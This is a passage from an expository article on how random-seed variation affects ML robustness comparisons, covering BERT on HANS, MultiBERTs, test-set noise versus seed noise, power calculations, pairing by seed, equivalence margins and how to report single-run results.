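McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes models' use of shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MultiNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table gives accuracy in percent on pairs where the shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

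| HANS examples | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different order (all five types below) | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| – Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
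| Second sentence is a complete clause or phrase of the first | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that BERT never recognizes a swapped subject and object, or that it does so about two-thirds of the time. In-distribution scores differed by at most 1.2 points across seeds, so they would not have revealed this variation.

Suppose two teams each fine-tune BERT once with identical code and compare scores on the first row of the table. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, they will differ by more than 11 points about half the time. If one team had added a robustness method that did nothing, it could easily have reported a large benefit or harm.

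Some conclusions would have been the same with any of the 100 seeds. Every model failed on passives, and none scored above 14% when the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. All 100 runs updated the whole model, so the experiment does not show how much a head on frozen BERT embeddings would vary between runs.

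### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Two runs can score differently on a test set even if they would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of new examples. For example, a test set might have 1,000 images, of which every run gets 900 right and has an even chance on each of the other 100. If a run's errors on those 100 images are independent, its accuracy has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.5 points, and all runs would be equally accurate on new examples. If instead each run gets either all 100 right or all 100 wrong, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the runs would differ on new examples too. Each image has the same error rate in both cases, but the standard deviation is larger in the second because the errors occur together.

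Jordan used this idea to separate the two kinds of variance. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test example i. If errors on different examples were independent, the variance of test accuracy would be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test examples. Subtracting this from the observed variance, and multiplying the result by n/(n − 1), gives an unbiased estimate of how much the runs truly differ.

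Across 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. Real differences between the networks therefore had a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points (0.033 without rounding). The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, but almost all of that gap was test-set noise.

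A simpler experiment confirmed this. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. Rerunning training and keeping the best seed would have raised the reported score without producing a better model.

The finding does not extend to all shifted data or to unstable fine-tuning. The table gives the estimated standard deviation between runs, in points, after removing test-set noise.

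| Model | Test set | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| Same | ImageNetV2, a close replication | 0.071 |
| Same | ObjectNet, a shifted photo collection | 0.179 |
| Same | ImageNet-R, renditions | 0.181 |
| Same | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | Sentence pairs, ID | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | Sentence pairs, ID | 2.08 |

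On the three clearly shifted image sets, the variance was at least six times as large as on ImageNetV2. Jordan links this to the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions that the training data do not cover. The two-number head above is the simplest case of this. The two BERT models had the same training data, so the tenfold difference between them comes from the model and how stably it trains.

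The same reasoning rules out test-set noise as the main cause of BERT's spread on HANS. Since εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is never more than 0.25, independent errors on n examples cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.5/√n. This limit is 5 points for 100 examples and falls as n grows. The observed standard deviation on examples with reordered words was 12 points, and HANS has far more than 100 such examples.

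Seed noise under shift can thus range from a fraction of a point to more than ten points. The frozen setup's 5.9-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch in the study by Kumar and colleagues comes from one run of each setup. Chance could easily explain that lead if fine-tuned CLIP varied as much as BERT on HANS, but not if it varied as little as Jordan's networks. Seed noise differs even between BERT-base and BERT-large, so an estimate from one model may not hold for another.

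Choosing a seed by its ID accuracy would not help much. Across Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet networks, accuracy on the ordinary validation set explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any shifted set. The only sizable correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other, presumably because both contain sketches.

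### The pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues started every BERT in their experiment from the same public encoder. They suspected that repeating the pretraining would add more variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, tested this by pretraining BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, then fine-tuning each copy five times on MultiNLI.

On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed on 88.3% of these examples, compared with 81.9% for two models from different copies. The fine-tuning seeds differed in both cases, so the drop in agreement must come from pretraining. The drop was smaller on ordinary MultiNLI examples, from 93.6% to 90.1%.

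The pretraining seed also matters when the encoder is frozen. Sellam and colleagues froze each of the 25 encoders and trained a small neural network on top to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between how strongly the system linked an occupation with men or women and the actual shares of men and women in it. Accuracy was similar across encoders, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

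Some of that range came from training the small network, so the researchers compared averages over five runs. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the 25 encoders, compared with 0.05 for sets of five runs drawn at random from all the encoders. In a check with 25 runs on each of two encoders, the average correlation was 0.37 for one and 0.57 for the other, a difference that training more heads on only one of them could not have revealed.

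When a robustness study uses one public encoder in both setups, neither setup measures how results vary between pretraining runs. The study's value of D may be accurate for that encoder but not for another copy from the same pretraining procedure. Repeating the pretraining is rarely practical. Each BERT copy took about 4.5 days on 16 specialized chips, and current encoders can require far more compute. Testing several public encoders takes less compute, but it is only a partial substitute because they also differ in architecture and data.

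Sellam and colleagues also showed that weak evidence can look convincing when an analysis covers only one source of error. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly draws pretraining seeds and test examples at random with replacement and recalculates the difference between two procedures. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT with text in which they had swapped male and female pronouns. One used this text from the start of pretraining, and the other added it at the end. The bias correlation was about 0.06 to 0.07 lower with the first. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the small test set of 60 occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132.

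### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Seed noise can vary greatly from task to task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 standard language tasks and tested it on ID data. The standard deviation of the scores (which the paper calls a variance) ranged from 0.07 points on a duplicate-question task to 18.22 on a version of RTE, a small set of sentence pairs.

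The average on that version of RTE was 69.6%. Two failed runs at about 47% and three good ones at about 84.5% would produce this average and spread. When some runs fail completely, a single seed gives either a good score or a failed one, and neither is close to the average.

Results tended to vary more across seeds when training sets were smaller, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so researchers cannot assume that one seed is enough for a large dataset. Zhou and colleagues also found no sign that seed 42, a popular default, does better than others. They cite a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

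One seed can decide a comparison. For example, *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) compared a linear classifier on 55 hand-designed text features with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. On the task of predicting which of two arguments people find more convincing, the linear classifier scored 0.775, while RoBERTa averaged 0.697 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.139. The study did not search for good training settings, which may have contributed to the variation between seeds.

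At least one of the ten RoBERTa runs almost certainly beat the linear classifier. If all ten scores had been between 0.5 (guessing) and the linear classifier's 0.775, with an average of 0.697, their standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.13, and the reported value is higher. The paper tested significance using only the seed-42 run, and found the linear classifier significantly better on this task. Such a test accounts for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs, so its result applies only to that one trained network. The average over ten seeds is better evidence about fine-tuning RoBERTa in general.

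Results from frozen encoders can also depend on the seed. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) trained small nonlinear networks on embeddings of clean and distorted images from four frozen chest X-ray encoders. They call this fine-tuning, although the encoders never changed. They ran the experiment first with seed 42, then with three more seeds. The scores are AUCs averaged over five kinds of distortion.

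| Encoder | Seed 42 | Mean of three more seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-WIN | 0.633 | About the same | At most 0.001 |
| RadJEPA | 0.616 | About the same | At most 0.001 |
| I-JEPA | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.006 |
| CheXWorld | 0.616 | 0.579 | 0.014 |

CheXWorld appeared to tie with RadJEPA with seed 42 alone, but was clearly behind with the other seeds. Its average before training on distorted images was about 0.54, on a smaller test set, so the apparent gain from that training falls from roughly 0.08 to 0.04 when the other seeds are included. Mansur and colleagues conclude that the gains do not depend on one seed, which seems right about their direction but not about the size of CheXWorld's gain. The other three encoders were stable across seeds, but this would not have reliably predicted CheXWorld's stability, even with the same kind of head and the same data.

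Single-seed results are especially likely to shrink when repeated if researchers selected them for being large. One example from outside robustness research is a 2026 study of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The researchers remeasured nine gaps that they had selected from single-seed results, and all nine shrank, by factors of about 1.5 to 3.1.

Some shrinkage is predictable. Suppose that the true gaps across many comparisons have variance T, that seed noise adds variance N, and that both follow bell-shaped curves centered on zero. The best estimate of a true gap is then

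observed gap × T/(T + N)

If the noise variance N equals the variance T of the true gaps, the average gap halves on replication. A shrinkage factor of 3.1 means the noise variance is about twice that of the true gaps. For the same reason, a study that tries ten robustness methods with one seed each and highlights the best will usually overstate that method's benefit.

### What one seed can still support

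One run is enough for several kinds of claim:

- A claim about one trained model. If a hospital plans to use a particular network, the accuracy of that network matters more than the average over seeds. The test set still has to be large and representative enough.
- A claim that something is possible. One BERT that scores 66% on swapped subjects and objects proves that fine-tuning on MultiNLI can produce such a model, though not that it usually does.
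- A comparison of linear heads that have a unique solution. More seeds would change nothing, so the effort is better spent on other encoders, training samples and test sets.
- An effect much larger than the seed noise for the same model, data and shift. The gains of at least 17.9 points that Gairola and colleagues found from pasting objects are an example. The runs they repeated barely differed, so their single baseline run would have to be extremely unlucky to explain gains of that size.
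- A pattern across many independent runs. If a method has no effect and ties are impossible, the chance that it wins all of eight separate comparisons is 1 in 256, even with one seed in each. The comparisons must use separately trained models, because eight test sets for one pair of models share the same training luck.

A claim that a method works in only one setup needs more than a single seed. Suppose a method raises worst-group accuracy by exactly 6 points on frozen embeddings, where the solver removes all seed noise. Under fine-tuning, one run of ERM scores 70% and one run of the method scores 69%, so E is −1 and D is −7. From these two runs, fine-tuning appears to have eliminated the benefit.

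If fine-tuned scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the standard deviation of E(fine-tuned) is √2 × 4, or 5.7 points. A method whose true effect is +6 in both setups would then show an effect of −1 or worse in about 11% of such experiments. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, this would almost never happen. The same two scores could come from either case, so a single seed cannot show which standard deviation applies.

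## How many runs a claim about both setups needs

Researchers can calculate how many runs a claim needs if they know roughly how much scores vary between seeds. In an illustrative case, scores for both the method and the baseline have a standard deviation between seeds of 0.5 points in the frozen setup and 2.5 points under fine-tuning, and all runs are independent.

Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, compared ways of choosing a small training set from an image pool with some rare classes, and tested the resulting classifiers on balanced data. On one benchmark, with 200 training images, the standard deviations over five seeds were 0.1 to 0.9 points for linear heads on frozen CLIP embeddings and 2.0 to 3.1 points under full fine-tuning.

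### One run per cell

The comparison has four cells, one for each combination of setup and training method. The variance of a difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances. With one run per cell, the robustness effect E therefore has variance 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation between seeds in that setup. The square root of this variance is the standard error of E, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect:

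SE(E frozen) = √(2 × 0.5²) = 0.7

SE(E fine-tuned) = √(2 × 2.5²) = 3.5

The difference between setups, D, subtracts one effect from the other, so the variances add again:

SE(D) = √(2 × 0.5² + 2 × 2.5²) = 3.6

If the method gains 4 points under fine-tuning, a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors to each side runs from −2.9 to 10.9 points, so the result is compatible with no gain. Even calculating this interval requires a value of σ from other experiments.

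### From standard errors to seeds

Averaging over n seeds in each cell divides every variance by n:

SE(E) = √(2σ²/n)  and  SE(D) = √(2(σ²frozen + σ²fine-tuned)/n)

A test at the 5% level declares an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Its power is the chance of this happening when there is a true effect of size δ. The estimates scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, that point has to sit at the threshold of 1.96 SE, so δ must be 2.8 SE. Solving for n gives

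n = 2σ²(2.8/δ)² for E  and  n = 2(σ²frozen + σ²fine-tuned)(2.8/δ)² for D.

Detecting a true effect of 4 points under fine-tuning takes 7 seeds per method (n = 6.1, rounded up). Detecting a true difference of 2 points between the setups takes 26 seeds per cell (n = 25.5, rounded up), which includes 52 fine-tuning runs.

| Seeds per cell | SE of fine-tuned E | Power for a 4-point E | SE of D | Power for a 2-point D |
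|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 20% | 3.6 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.1 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 72% | 1.6 | 24% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 85% | 1.4 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 95% | 1.1 | 42% |
| 26 | 0.7 | Over 99% | 0.7 | 81% |

The increase from 7 to 26 seeds comes almost entirely from halving the target effect δ, which quadruples n. Detecting a 2-point effect under fine-tuning alone would take 25 seeds. Even an unlimited number of frozen runs would only reduce the fine-tuning requirement from 26 seeds to 25.

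These figures use a normal approximation that treats σ as known. A t-test estimates σ from the runs and uses a higher threshold to allow for error in that estimate. With 7 seeds per method, it has about 78% power to detect the 4-point effect, so that effect needs 8. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends t-based intervals for small samples and suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum.

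The larger risk is a bad estimate of σ. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) found that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a pilot study of five runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%. For normally distributed scores, this happens in about one pilot in six. In the illustrative case, σ would be estimated at 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the formula would give three seeds, which have only 50% power. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, and more seeds than the formula gives.

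They also show that a test with few seeds can find an effect that does not exist. When they compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm, with five seeds in each set, one set beat the other with a p-value of 0.031.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) illustrates the opposite error. On one noisy task, the paper's method did not differ significantly from its baselines in a test with five seeds. In a simulation that drew from those scores and assumed that the baselines' worst cases were 1.5 times as large, the estimated power was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When the test was run with fifteen seeds, the method differed significantly from every baseline.

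### When pairing by seed helps

Researchers often run the method and the baseline with the same seeds and subtract the scores seed by seed. If the two scores have a covariance of C, the standard error becomes

SE(E) = √((σ²method + σ²baseline − 2C)/n).

With equal standard deviations, C is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, and pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. If ρ were 0.5 under fine-tuning, the formula would ask for 4 pairs instead of 7 independent seeds per method. (A paired t-test would need about 6.)

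Pairing runs by seed can greatly reduce variance. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma suggests that each seed led both runs toward the same kind of tax regime.

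Fine-tuned classifiers may not behave this way, since in Jordan's networks even a tiny change to one weight removed almost all the similarity between runs with the same seed. If ρ is near zero, pairing gains nothing and makes a difference slightly harder to detect, because a t-test on 7 pairs has a threshold of 2.45 standard errors, compared with 2.18 for an unpaired test on the same runs. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the standard error larger. Pairing across setups has no effect when the frozen solver always returns the same head, because a constant has zero covariance with the fine-tuned results.

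Pairing should work much better when two methods share a trained network. If a researcher fits two different heads to the same fine-tuned encoder, an unusually good or bad encoder affects both scores.

### Small groups and test-set error

More seeds do not make up for a small test set. If a model gets 80 of the worst group's 100 test examples right, the binomial standard error is 4 points, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such examples is 70.8% to 87.3%.

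Comparing two models on the same examples removes some of this error, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the method gets 84 examples right and the baseline 80, with 10 that only the method gets right and 6 that only the baseline does. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.45, the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model.

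Averaging over seeds shows more precisely how the two methods perform on those 100 examples, but not how they would perform on others from the same group. Suppose the method's average advantage varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 30 points. Over 100 examples this contributes 30/√100 = 3 points of error, so the full standard error of the fine-tuned effect is

√(12.5/n + 3²).

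With 7 seeds, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the power to detect a 4-point effect falls from 85% to 23%. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard error would be 3 points.

The opposite mistake is to treat test examples as extra training runs. Krishnamachari calls this pseudoreplication, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, warns that its 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Octadion and colleagues faced a similar problem because they evaluated each trained model on ten calibration splits. To compute their intervals, they resampled the training seeds first, then the splits within each seed.

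### "Significant in one setup, not in the other"

Suppose a study with 7 seeds per cell finds an effect of +2 points in both setups. The frozen effect has a standard error of 0.27 and is highly significant, while the fine-tuned effect has a standard error of 1.34 and a p-value of 0.13. A paper could report that the method works only on frozen embeddings, even though the estimate of D is zero. If the true effect were +2 in both setups, about two-thirds of such studies would find a significant effect only on frozen embeddings, because fine-tuned scores are noisier.

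An effect can also be significant in both setups and still differ between them. With 7 seeds, effects of +1 point on frozen embeddings and +5 points under full fine-tuning would both be significant, and so would the 4-point difference between them. A claim that an effect differs between setups needs a test or an interval for the difference, D.

This matters even when the effects have opposite signs, as in the subset-selection study. On the benchmark with 200 training images, the researchers' method scored 1.1 points below class-balanced sampling with frozen embeddings and 1.1 points above it under fine-tuning, so D is +2.2. If the runs are treated as independent, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.0 for D. The method clearly did worse with frozen embeddings, where it trailed on all five seeds, but its apparent advantage under fine-tuning could easily be chance.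 Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that fine-tuning did not meaningfully change the results.

### Equivalence margins

A non-significant D does not show that an effect is stable, since a study with very few seeds would almost always produce a non-significant D. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which trains every model with three seeds, notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not every effect. It calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With the illustrative fine-tuning spread, that threshold is about 5 points, so the rule would miss a true 4-point effect more than half the time.

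To support a claim of stability, researchers can choose an equivalence margin M before the experiment, which is the largest difference between setups that they would consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% interval for D lies entirely between −M and M, or

|D| + 1.645 × SE(D) < M.

With a margin of 2 points and 7 seeds per cell, 1.645 × SE(D) is 2.2, so the study could not show equivalence even if it observed a D of zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true D is zero, it would need 28 seeds per cell, or 7 if the margin were 4 points.

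The margin has to be based on what matters in practice, because anyone who sees the results first can choose a margin that fits them. In their frozen experiments, Octadion and colleagues tested the small spreads in worst-group coverage under per-group thresholds against a margin of 5 points. All eight spreads passed, but they acknowledge that they had not fixed the margin in advance, which makes the test less convincing.

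### Rules fixed in advance

Two studies from 2026 show how to decide how results will be interpreted before running the experiments. Xu and colleagues first recorded each experiment and its decision rule in a ledger. They counted their method as beating a baseline if its average over five seeds was higher and it won on at least four of the five seeds, paired by seed. They predicted that it would beat class-balanced sampling on rare classes, then tested this in eight new settings and reported all of them. The method's average was higher in seven settings, but it met the rule in only five, and in one it was 5 points worse.

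The rule is easy to apply but fairly lenient. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least four of five seeds with probability 6/32, or 19%, so a single success is weak evidence. Five successes in eight settings would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the settings were independent, but these share some data. Because the rule accepts more false positives than the 5% test with five seeds, it would detect a true 4-point effect more often in the illustrative fine-tuning case, about 87% of the time compared with 72%.

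*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared fully fine-tuned networks with vision transformers that learn to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which record the parts of an image the network combines. The study had no frozen setup. It measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, preregistered a threshold of one percentage point, and compared runs with the same seed for three seeds. The fine-tuned networks led by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points under the preregistered stopping rule. When the copying networks completed their full training schedules, the gaps shrank to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points, below the threshold for two of the three seeds.

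Ponnock then added a penalty that made the attention maps more varied, predicting that this would improve robustness. The average change was less than one point at all four penalty strengths. But at the weakest, the three pairs changed by +1.5, +0.2 and −2.6 points. Their average is −0.3, with a 95% interval of −5.5 to +4.9. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 20 such pairs. Ponnock therefore reports "no detectable response" and does not claim that the effect is smaller than a point. The study also keeps the uncertainty from the choice of test images separate from the variation between seeds.

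### Reporting a single fine-tuning run

Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues (2025), in *TabiBERT*, set a good example for studies that cannot repeat every run. They fine-tuned five language models on 27 Turkish datasets and state that each main score comes from a single run. They then repeated the two closest comparisons between their model and its main rival with five seeds. A lead of 0.18 points fell to 0.11, slightly less than the standard deviation between seeds, and a deficit of 0.25 fell to 0.06. They describe all margins below one point as indicative. That cutoff may still be too lenient for some datasets, since they report that single-seed fine-tuning was unstable on a question-answering dataset with only 833 training examples.

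An author who can afford only one fine-tuning run of each method should report:

- Both fine-tuned scores and the seed, with a plain statement that each score comes from one run.
- The frozen effect with a proper interval, since repeating frozen runs is cheap.
- An estimate of σ from published repeats of the same model, data and shift if any exist, and the interval for E that it implies. If there are none, the author should say that the seed noise is unknown.
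- The number of test examples in the worst group, and the number that only one of the two models gets right. A binomial interval belongs here too, with a label saying that it covers only test-set error.
- The criterion for calling the method better, and whether the author chose it before seeing the results.

In the illustrative case, the author could write that the method gained 4 points in one pair of fine-tuning runs, that seed noise of 2.5 points would put the true effect between −3 and 11, and that the experiment cannot show whether the effect differs between setups. If the budget covers only one fine-tuning run in total, the author has no fine-tuned baseline to subtract and can make claims about the method's effect only in the frozen setup.
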